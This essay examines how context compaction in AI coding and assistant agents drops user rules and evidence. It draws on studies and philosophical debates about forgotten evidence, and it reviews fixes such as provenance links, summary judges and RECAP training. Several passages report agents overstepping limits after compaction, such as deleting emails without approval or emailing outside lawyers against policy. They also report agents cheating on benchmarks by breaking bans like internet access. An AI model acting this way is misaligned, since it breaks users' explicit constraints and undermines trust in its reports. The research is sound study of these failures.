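The payments rule is more like an instruction from an ordinary working session. To study such instructions, Salle and colleagues used SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between programmers and coding agents. From 44 sessions they extracted 269 constraints that were still in force when compaction happened. The next summary kept 81% of them. It dropped only 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone, such as the payments rule. A second judge, from a different company, found somewhat more loss overall (24.5%) but the same contrast between requirements and the other two groups.

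Their explanation for why summaries omit rules is that a summariser writes down what the agent needs to continue, and an agent can continue without its rules.

A survival rate of 81% is far higher than the 17% that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Lost in Context Compaction*. Salle and colleagues call this study COMPINT, though its test suite is now named ConPact. Wang's team wrote 15 constraints, such as an order not to act without permission, and inserted them into records of about 100,000 tokens taken from chats, agents' tool use and online research. Most of the summarisers were models that anyone can download: gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-E4B. Two methods that don't have a model write a summary preserved almost nothing. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on longer records, did best, but the share of constraints it kept ranged from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the material.

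The inserted constraints had little to do with the surrounding text, which may make them unusually easy to lose. So Wang and colleagues also took 126 constraints from real bug reports that agents had worked on. No summariser kept more than 28.6% of those. The length of the record seems to matter a lot. In the agents' records, the best summarisers kept about 90% of the constraints when the record was only 10,000 tokens long. Constraints near the end of the record usually survived better, and it helped if the user called the constraint important. In the running example, the user mentioned the payments rule in passing, partway through the task, so a summary would probably be more likely to drop it.

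None of these studies includes the newest flagship models, and Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries. GPT-5.4 dropped fewer rules than the older GPT-5.3-Codex, but it still dropped more than half on average.

### Why task scores barely change

Someone who judged compaction by whether agents finish their work might not notice any of this. Salle and colleagues varied the point at which compaction began from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, which made the GPT models compact between about one and 28 times per run. Besides ProgramBench, they used PaperBench, where agents reproduce the results of machine learning papers, and PostTrainBench, where agents have ten hours to train a small language model further. Earlier compaction made no measurable difference for Opus and GPT-5.4, whose windows hold about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, whose window holds 400,000, scored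 0.38 on PaperBench with the earliest compaction but about 0.60 when compaction began at 260,000 tokens or later.

They also compared five methods of compaction at the 160,000-token setting. None did better than having the model write its own summary.

| Method | PaperBench results |
|---|---|
| The model summarises its own work | GPT-5.4 scored 0.59 and GPT-5.3-Codex 0.38 |
| The same, with old tool outputs cleared as the agent works | Little change for any model |
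| The same, with the full history saved to a file | Little change for Opus and GPT-5.4; Codex fell to about 0.24 |
| The same, with older reasoning removed first | GPT-5.4 fell to 0.43; no drop for Opus or Codex |
| A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes the summary | GPT-5.4 fell to 0.43 and Codex to 0.18; no clear change for Opus |

Salle and colleagues did only two runs per task and setting, and they reduced PaperBench to three papers, so they could have missed small effects. The larger pattern still makes sense. In these benchmarks the goal never changes and the agent's work stays on disk, so an agent that has forgotten what it wrote can open the file. The ban on internet access isn't written in any file, and a score that counts passed tests doesn't fall when an agent cheats. When they rescored the runs and gave zero to those that broke a rule, scores did fall as compactions increased,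 though longer runs also give agents more time to cheat.

More severe compaction can make an agent complete fewer tasks. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) starts from tasks that an agent reliably solves and cuts the context to a tenth of its length. The agent then solved between 46.0% and 68.5% of the tasks, depending on which model wrote the summary.

### Do agents break the rules they have lost?

Dropping a rule from a summary does no harm if the agent never has occasion to break it. On ProgramBench, Salle and colleagues found that agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases where the summary had dropped it (0.6%) and in 3 of 1,040 cases where the summary had kept it (0.3%). The first rate is about twice the second, but with so few violations the difference could easily be chance. In SWE-chat, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that came up again and 26 of the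 137 that were kept, which is inconclusive for the same reason. Opus usually cheated before its first compaction, when the rules were still in its context. Salle and colleagues don't claim that dropping the rules caused the violations.

Wang and colleagues asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, and told it not to act without their approval. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it received a message to continue that didn't approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the rule in 75 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule (8%).

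When the user repeated the rule right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In the session described in detail, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. If that was common, it would explain why restoring the rule didn't fully solve the problem, since the rule against acting would have conflicted with the task in the summary.

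In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In one scenario, an agent is told not to email anyone outside the company, works on other things for a while, and is then asked to send a contract to an outside lawyer. No model broke the rules while they were still in its context. After compaction replaced the history with a summary, the models broke the rules in 30% of cases, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Agents that had never received the rules took the forbidden actions 47% of the time.

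Further tests by Chen strongly suggest that omitting the rules from the summary caused the violations. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 60% of cases when its summary omitted them and in none when Chen put them back into the same summary. An agent's good record can also depend on which model writes its summaries, since GLM-5.1 broke the rules 53% of the time when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries and 7% when it worked from its own.

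These rates are much higher than those on ProgramBench because every scenario ends with a request to do what the rule forbids, and because Chen kept the summaries very short. When the limit rose from 15 words to 300, violations fell from 28% to 7%. The experiments therefore show that losing a rule can lead to violations when the rule becomes relevant, but they don't measure how often that happens in ordinary work.

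Compaction raised violations of a company's own policies, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing someone's social security number, by only 6 points. A model learns the safety norms in training, so it can follow them even when the summary omits them, but its training could not have taught it to leave this user's payments table alone.

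### Keeping rules outside the summary

Since a rule is something the user has said, software can keep it without relying on the summariser. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read only the user's messages, list any constraints, and attach the list to each summary. The list contained over 90% of the constraints, and agents that had it chose the compliant action 93–96% of the time in a multiple-choice test. Telling the summariser to preserve constraints worked much less well, as it still kept fewer than 40% of them on the chat records.

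The rule's position also matters. Chen found that compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in the system message, which the tool never summarises, but increased them by 50 points when the same rule was in an ordinary user message. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, OpenAI's Codex restores its initial context after compaction. That should protect instructions given at the start of a session, but not the payments rule in the running example, which the user gave later.

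Caveats are harder to protect in this way. The warning about the build was in a tool's output, among thousands of lines that nobody needs to keep, so a program that reads only the user's messages would miss it. The warning also doesn't look like a caveat by itself. "Build dated Tuesday" is a reason for doubt only to someone who knows that the code changed on Wednesday and that the summary will report a test count. To keep the warning, the summariser has to look through the history for reasons to doubt each claim. In the survey, only Google's Gemini CLI had any step for checking its own summaries.

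## What happens when a summary keeps a conclusion and drops its grounds

In the running example, the summary states that the date-format change causes the failures, but omits the error messages and the scratch-copy trial behind that conclusion. Unlike with the test count, there was never any evidence against this conclusion. The trial was sound and the conclusion is true; the agent has lost only its evidence. Most philosophers agree that such a belief is still justified, but they disagree about how strongly. After compaction, the agent can no longer answer a sceptical user by describing the trial and can only repeat the conclusion.

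### How much justification is left

Laurence BonJour and Thomas Kelly both raise an objection about lost evidence in their chapters of *Goldman and His Critics* (2016). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a person may forget evidence that justified her belief to a very high degree, and the loss should make at least some difference to how justified she is now. Suppose a woman looks at her passport and sees that it expires in June. Two years later she still believes this but has no memory of having looked. She should be less confident about booking a flight for May than she would have been on the day she checked.

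Goldman can reply that the justification may decline without disappearing. Preservationism proper says only that the belief is still prima facie justified, which could be true even if the justification is weak. This reply saves the thesis but makes it much less useful because, as Frise points out, if justification falls below what knowledge requires, preservationism no longer explains how people know so much of what they have stored in memory. An agent has a similar problem, because a little justification may be enough to open a file but not to delete the only copy.

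Huemer gives a different reason for thinking that justification fades. He writes that "the passage of time introduces new possibilities of error", so a belief may lose some justification even if the person hasn't forgotten anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia questions whether time itself does this. It describes two people who begin in the same mental state and end in the same mental state, one after an hour and the other after a year, and gives no clear reason why the second should be less justified. That seems right, but Huemer's idea works better for agents if we count rewrites instead of hours. A stored summary stays word for word the same however long it sits, but a model that compacts it ten times in an afternoon has ten chances to get the entry wrong.

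On another view, an agent may lose no warrant by forgetting its evidence. The philosopher Brian Weatherson learned in 2005, from a computer screen, that the White Sox had won. He thinks that once he knew they had won, that fact became part of his evidence, and that his evidence today is no longer what the screen looked like. Similarly, if the trial gave the agent knowledge of what causes the failures, that knowledge is now part of its evidence, and it no longer needs the trial. This is close to Longworth's suggestion about the sycamore behind the curtains, and it has a similar limit. It applies only to things the agent really knew, and the agent can't tell from its summary which entries those are.

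The two sides may be compatible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, McGrath suggests that someone who keeps her original evidence along with a belief may have justification that is harder to defeat, though not greater. If so, an agent that loses the evidence may be as justified as before until somebody challenges the belief. Suppose the user writes, "I think the new library is causing this." If the trial is still in its context, the agent can answer that the failures stopped when it changed the date format and left the library alone, but if it has only the summary, it has to weigh one unexplained statement against another. This explains why the loss feels serious even to people who think the belief is still justified.

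When a summary drops the grounds, the agent also loses the chance to draw further conclusions from them. *About Time* discusses a diner who works out the tip correctly but never forms a belief about the result, and asks how long she goes on having justification for believing it. Suppose the error messages also showed that the failures occur only for dates before 2000, but the agent had not noticed this. Preservationism proper doesn't apply, since the agent has no belief to preserve. Once the messages are gone, it is hard to see what reason the agent still has to believe that the failures are limited to those dates. A summary could therefore preserve every conclusion the agent had drawn and still leave it less able to learn from its own work.

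### When a forgotten source turns out to be bad

Frise's second argument against preservationism adds a reason to doubt the forgotten evidence. Years ago, Brown read a textbook called *United States History* and learned something from it. She still believes it but has forgotten all her evidence, including that it came from that book. Today she discovers that the book is mostly false. Frise asks whether her belief is still justified.

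If she is no longer justified, she differs from her mental twin, who learned the same thing from a different book, *American History*. The twin has also forgotten her source and also learns today that *United States History* is mostly false. The two women have the same beliefs and the same present evidence, and neither connects the news with this belief, yet only the first has lost her justification. Frise finds that implausible, and he adds that it would happen constantly. Psychologists have found that people are bad at remembering where they learned things, so whenever someone discovered that a source was unreliable, many of her beliefs might become unjustified without her noticing.

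If Brown is still justified, preservationists have a different problem, which is that she may keep an old belief that rests only on that textbook, though she couldn't justifiably adopt a new one on its authority. Frise calls this grandfathering, as when a new building code exempts old houses. He also thinks it makes inherited justification too hard to remove. To lose it, Brown would need a reason to think that all her support for the belief, past and present, was inadequate, and the less she remembers about her sources, the harder that is to find. Learning that her history teacher was a prankster who had chosen a misleading textbook on purpose wouldn't be enough, because for all she knows she also heard the claim in a documentary or from a friend.

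Preservationists disagree about whether a forgotten source's bad reputation affects the justification of a belief based on it. Frise reports that Andrew Naylor and Senor think it does, while Harman and McGrath think it doesn't. Frise himself suggests that forgotten evidence doesn't justify anything, in which case preservationism is false.

McGrath's distinction between a belief's historical justification and a person's justification for retaining it makes the first option easier to defend than Frise allows. Brown is reasonable to go on believing, because she can't connect the news with this belief. But the belief no longer has good historical justification, and a friend who knew where she had learned it would tell her to drop it. The drawback of this defence is that preservationism becomes a theory about the historical justification of Brown's belief and no longer covers what it would be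 reasonable for her to think.

### The faulty search tool

An agent can easily end up in Brown's position. Suppose its summary includes the entry "12 of the 15 files use the date library." The agent could have learned this by opening the files or by using a code-search tool. Hours later, it discovers that the tool has been searching last month's copy of the program. The entry doesn't show which method the agent used.

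Frise's twins correspond to two agents with the same summary. One relied on the search tool, while the other opened all fifteen files. Both have now learned that the tool was faulty. If forgotten sources still matter, only the second agent's belief is justified. Otherwise, both agents may keep relying on the entry, even though neither would accept a new result from the same tool.

Both agents could instead become somewhat less confident in everything the tool might have told them. Suppose a summary has 50 entries, ten of which came from the tool. Results from the tool are right 40% of the time, and the other entries are right 95% of the time. If the agent can't tell them apart, its confidence in each should be

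$$\frac{40 \times 0.95 + 10 \times 0.40}{50} = 0.84.$$

Brown could hardly work this out, because she has learned from thousands of sources over many years. An agent that has used five tools since this morning may have a fair idea of how much it learned from each. Frise's claim that forgotten sources are too hard to discredit is therefore weaker for agents than for people.

The adjustment still lowers the agent's trust in the 40 sound entries because of a tool that had nothing to do with them. To be safe, the agent would have to recheck all 50 entries instead of ten. The summariser could have prevented most of this by adding two or three words to each entry, such as "from code search". It might sometimes have named the wrong tool, but even imperfect labels would leave fewer entries to recheck.

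### How confident should a reader be who cannot check?

The same reasoning applies when no particular source is under suspicion. Suppose an agent has only its summary and no way of checking it. Let $g$ be the share of entries that are supported, $c$ the probability that a supported entry is true, and $d$ the probability that an unsupported one is true. If the agent can't tell the two kinds apart, its confidence in any entry should be

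$$gc + (1-g)d.$$

Min and Chen's counts give a value for $g$ of 0.966 for exact identifiers and 0.79 for decisions. The other two numbers here are invented for illustration: $c = 0.95$ and $d = 0.30$. Then

$$0.966 \times 0.95 + 0.034 \times 0.30 \approx 0.93,$$

$$0.79 \times 0.95 + 0.21 \times 0.30 \approx 0.81.$$

So after compaction, the agent should be about 93% confident in an identifier such as a file path and about 81% confident in something the summary lists as a decision, no matter how certain it was of either before.

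The gap between these results depends heavily on $d$. If unsupported entries were true almost as often as supported ones, it would hardly matter how many entries had support. In Min and Chen's annotated sample, both kinds were about equally safe to follow, but an entry can be safe to follow without being true.

None of this refutes preservationism. The 81% figure is an average over entries that the agent can't tell apart, while a preservationist is asking about a particular entry. If that entry records what a sound trial showed, she can say that it has the same warrant it had before compaction and that an invented entry on the next line has none, even though the agent should be 81% confident in both.

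An engineer who has the agent's history can use the preservationist's verdict, but the agent can't, because it doesn't know which of its entries were well supported. If a preservationist also said that the agent should be as sure of a supported entry as it was originally, the agent couldn't follow that advice.

The average also falls as compactions accumulate. Suppose each compaction leaves a supported entry supported with probability 0.966, and that what happens at one compaction makes no difference to the next. The chance that the entry is still supported after ten compactions is

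$$0.966^{10} \approx 0.71.$$

With the same $c$ and $d$, confidence in the entry would fall from 93% to about 76%.

This calculation is only an illustration. It uses the share of entries in a summary that had support, which Min and Chen measured, as the chance that a given entry survives being rewritten, which is a different quantity. The independence assumption is also doubtful. A model that copied a path correctly once will probably copy it correctly again, while an awkwardly worded finding may be at risk every time. At the other extreme, if 3.4% of entries went wrong at the first compaction and the rest were always copied correctly, the share would still be 0.966 after ten compactions. The true share could lie anywhere between these figures, and it probably differs for paths and for conclusions.

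### Keeping the grounds within reach

The model assumes that the agent can't check its entries, but software can be built to let the agent check them. *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) describes a memory system that stores what an assistant's returning users say in many sessions over weeks. The design would also suit an agent summarising one long task.

Eywa saves each message unaltered before a model extracts any facts from it. Ordinary code then marks items such as dates, names, amounts and version numbers. When the model proposes a fact, the software checks that its wording overlaps enough with the source, that any exact values match, that its subject appears in the source, and that it keeps any "not" or "maybe". The software stores facts that pass in memory with a link to their source message. In an audit, these checks rejected 11 of 132 proposed facts, mostly because the wording overlapped too little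 or the model had invented a value. About two-thirds of the proposed facts contained no exact value to compare, so only the looser checks could test them.

Links like these would largely solve the problem of the faulty search tool. The agent could list every entry that came from the tool, recheck those, and leave the others alone. The links wouldn't show that the remaining entries are true. As Joshi puts it, "Provenance establishes source support, not external truth." If a user says something false, the system will accurately record who said it and when.

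Whether a link also changes the agent's warrant before anyone follows it depends on the theory. On the time-slice view, a stored trial justifies nothing until the agent looks at it, but the link itself may still count as evidence. If the software gives links only to entries that have passed a good check, a linked entry is more likely to be supported. In the model above, knowing that an entry was supported would raise the agent's confidence from 81% to 95%, even if the agent opened nothing. A preservationist would say that the link adds nothing to the standing the entry already had but helps the agent find out about it.

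When the agent follows the link and reads about the trial again, it regains grounds it had lost, but this doesn't show that its warrant survived in the meantime. Someone who has forgotten a proof and works through it again is justified by the proof she has just gone through, whether or not her belief was justified the day before. Preservationists and their critics can agree that she is justified now. They disagree only about whether she was justified while the proof was forgotten, and that question matters much less for an agent that rechecks everything important before acting on it.

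To find out why it reached a conclusion, an agent needs the stored output of the original trial, which shows what happened when the agent ran it. If the program has changed since, only a new trial will show whether the conclusion still holds. Repeating a trial also gives the agent new evidence, so its conclusion can be better justified than it was at the start. Some grounds can't be reproduced by rerunning a trial. If the user mentioned in passing that the failures began on Wednesday, the agent has to find the message or ask again.

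Stored grounds are also of little use if the agent doesn't find them. Salle and colleagues tried saving the full history to a file and found no consistent improvement. Eywa's results are better, but they measure how well a model answers questions about old conversations, which is a different task. On LoCoMo, a set of such questions, it answered 1,389 of 1,540 correctly (90.2%) when Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the memories and answered from them. On another set, LongMemEval-S, it answered 88.2% of 500 correctly with GPT-4o in both roles. Joshi did not test Eywa without its links, so these scores don't show how much the links contribute. In ordinary use, Eywa mostly gives the answering model the extracted facts, not the messages behind them.

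Of the 59 wrong answers on LongMemEval-S, 27 occurred because the search failed to find the relevant fact, and another 12 because the system found it but cut it before the model saw it. In 12 more, the model that wrote the memories had never extracted the fact, so the original message was still in storage but nothing pointed to it. Seven questions required combining several memories. Only one error occurred because the answering model was given the evidence but failed to use it.

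Frise has a similar case about a person. Black has a justified belief stored in memory, but when someone asks him about it, he tries to recall it and nothing comes to mind. If his belief is still exactly as justified as before, then oddly he has more justification after recalling nothing than he would after a dim recollection, which would presumably justify the belief less than a clear one. If his justification has dropped, Frise thinks other theories explain the drop more simply than preservationism can. A preservationist might answer that one failure to recall something doesn't show that the memory is gone, since people often remember a name a minute after giving up. Likewise, an agent whose search fails may find the fact by searching with different words. Until then, the agent has to act without the fact, even if it is still in the database.

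### Checking a summary while the evidence is still there

The best time to check a summary is before the history disappears. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Slipstream*, describe a way to do this that also saves time. Normally the agent waits while a model writes the summary. With Slipstream, the agent keeps working from the full history in the meantime. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has usually taken a few new steps, and a judge model compares the summary with them. The judge checks whether an agent with this summary would pursue the same plan, and whether the summary contains the facts that the steps relied on. If either check fails, the judge describes what is wrong, and the software repairs the summary before the agent starts using it.

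In one example from Chen and colleagues, an agent was looking for a first name shared by two people whose mothers also shared a first name. It had partly confirmed "Tom" and had not yet checked "Declan" and "Brian". The summary listed only Declan and Brian as still to be verified, so the agent never went back to Tom, which was the right answer. An agent with the full history would have continued with Tom, and a judge that saw this would notice that Tom was missing from the summary. About 90% of the failures they traced to compaction were omissions like this one.

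They tested the method with the models Qwen3.5-9B and Seed-OSS-36B on SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair software, and BrowseComp, where agents find obscure facts on the web.

| | BrowseComp | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps taken while the summary is written | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| First errors that appear within one step | 97% | 60% |
| First errors that appear within three steps | 100% | 88% |
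| Summaries the judge rejects | 1.0–3.5% | 5.4–8.5% |
| Increase in tasks solved, in percentage points | 1.3–4.6 | 2.6–8.8 |

Agents also finished 11.3% to 39.7% sooner. When Chen and colleagues kept the parallel work but accepted every summary, one of the models finished its software tasks sooner but solved about as many as with ordinary compaction, so the gain in accuracy came from the judge. Rejecting so few summaries may help so much because the coding agents compacted whenever their context reached 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. A single task could therefore involve many summaries, and one bad summary could ruin it. Agents that compact only at 150,000 tokens might gain less.

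The method is good at preserving what the agent is about to use, but that doesn't always include the grounds for it. Suppose the agent starts restoring the old date format while the summary is being written. It needs only the conclusion about the format to do that, so the judge could accept a summary that omits the trial. The judge would require the trial only if the agent's latest reasoning relied on it. The summary could also lose the payments rule if the agent had no reason to touch the payments table during those few steps. The table of percentages covers errors that showed up in the agent's actions, and an omission that makes no difference until the next day is much harder to trace to a summary.

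The comparison also doesn't show that the agent was right, which can only be checked by examining the trial it learned from. If the agent drew a wrong conclusion from a careless trial, its next steps would still rely on that conclusion, and a summary that repeated it would pass. Preservationists should accept this result, since on their view memory is supposed to preserve a belief with whatever warrant it already had.

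### Acting as if the grounds were still there

Slipstream corrects individual summaries, whereas *RECAP* trains a model to write better ones. The idea is that after a good summary the agent behaves as it would have behaved with its full history. Write $h$ for the full context, $\tilde{h}$ for the shortened one, and $\pi(a \mid h)$ for the probability that the model takes action $a$ given $h$. *RECAP* measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

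$$D = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{h}) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid \tilde{h})}{\pi(a \mid h)}.$$

Suppose the agent in the test count example can only rerun the tests or report the count. If it could see the warning about the outdated build, it would rerun the tests with probability 0.9 and report the count with probability 0.1. With a summary that omits the warning, those probabilities would be 0.2 and 0.8. Then $D = 0.8 \ln 8 + 0.2 \ln \tfrac{2}{9} \approx 1.36$. If a better summary raised the probability of rerunning the tests to 0.85, $D$ would be about 0.01. The real calculation adds up the differences token by token until the next compaction or the end of the task.

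Training uses this measure to reward summaries that make little difference to the agent's behaviour, and to adjust the agent's later actions so that, working from a summary, it acts more like an agent with the full history. The experiments used a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and compared these signals with ordinary training, which rewards only success at the task. BrowseComp-Plus is a more controlled version of BrowseComp.

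| Training | Context limit | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success only | 32,000 tokens, with compaction | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| Adding the reward for summaries | 32,000 tokens, with compaction | 56.7% | 47.9% |
| Adding the training of later actions | 32,000 tokens, with compaction | 60.3% | 47.1% |
| Adding both | 32,000 tokens, with compaction | 62.8% | 51.1% |
| Task success only | 128,000 tokens, no compaction | 63.8% | 55.5% |

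With both signals, the agent did nearly as well on BrowseComp-Plus as one that never had to compact, but it still trailed by more than four points on the software tasks. BrowseComp-Plus results varied by several points from run to run, so the small differences there mean little.

This is an impressive way to limit the damage compaction does to an agent's work, and it can protect caveats as well as conclusions. A summary that omits the warning about the build scores badly if the warning would have changed what the agent did next. But an agent can behave as if it had good grounds without having them. Suppose that in training, agents that had identified the cause of a bug were usually right and seldom needed to check again. Training the later actions will then teach an agent to act on a recorded cause without checking. It will do the same when the summariser has invented the cause, because its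 readiness to act comes from its training, not from anything it found out about this program.

The agent would then resemble Owens's jealous man, whose belief was as firm as it should be, but only because of the hypnotist. Training could likewise give an agent the right level of confidence in its entries on average. A reliabilist can say that the agent's beliefs are justified if acting on such entries is a reliable habit, much as people are justified in trusting their eyes. For Owens, it would still matter whether this particular entry is in the summary because of the trial.

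The trained agents also made fewer tool calls, averaging 19.9 per task instead of 23.4 on BrowseComp-Plus and 145.6 instead of 158.9 on SWE-bench Verified. *RECAP* suggests that they wasted less effort repeating earlier work, which is plausible because they also solved more tasks. But rechecking a conclusion takes tool calls too, and the totals don't show which kind of call the agents cut. A developer could find out by putting a false conclusion into a summary and seeing whether the agent tests it before relying on it.

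The difference also affects what the agent can truthfully tell the user. If it has just repeated the scratch-copy trial, it can say that it has confirmed the cause of the failures, but if it has only the entry, it can say that its notes give the date-format change as the cause. The repair might be the same and the tests might pass either way, but a user deciding whether to undo the same change in ten other programs would want to know whether the agent had just confirmed the cause or was relying on its notes.
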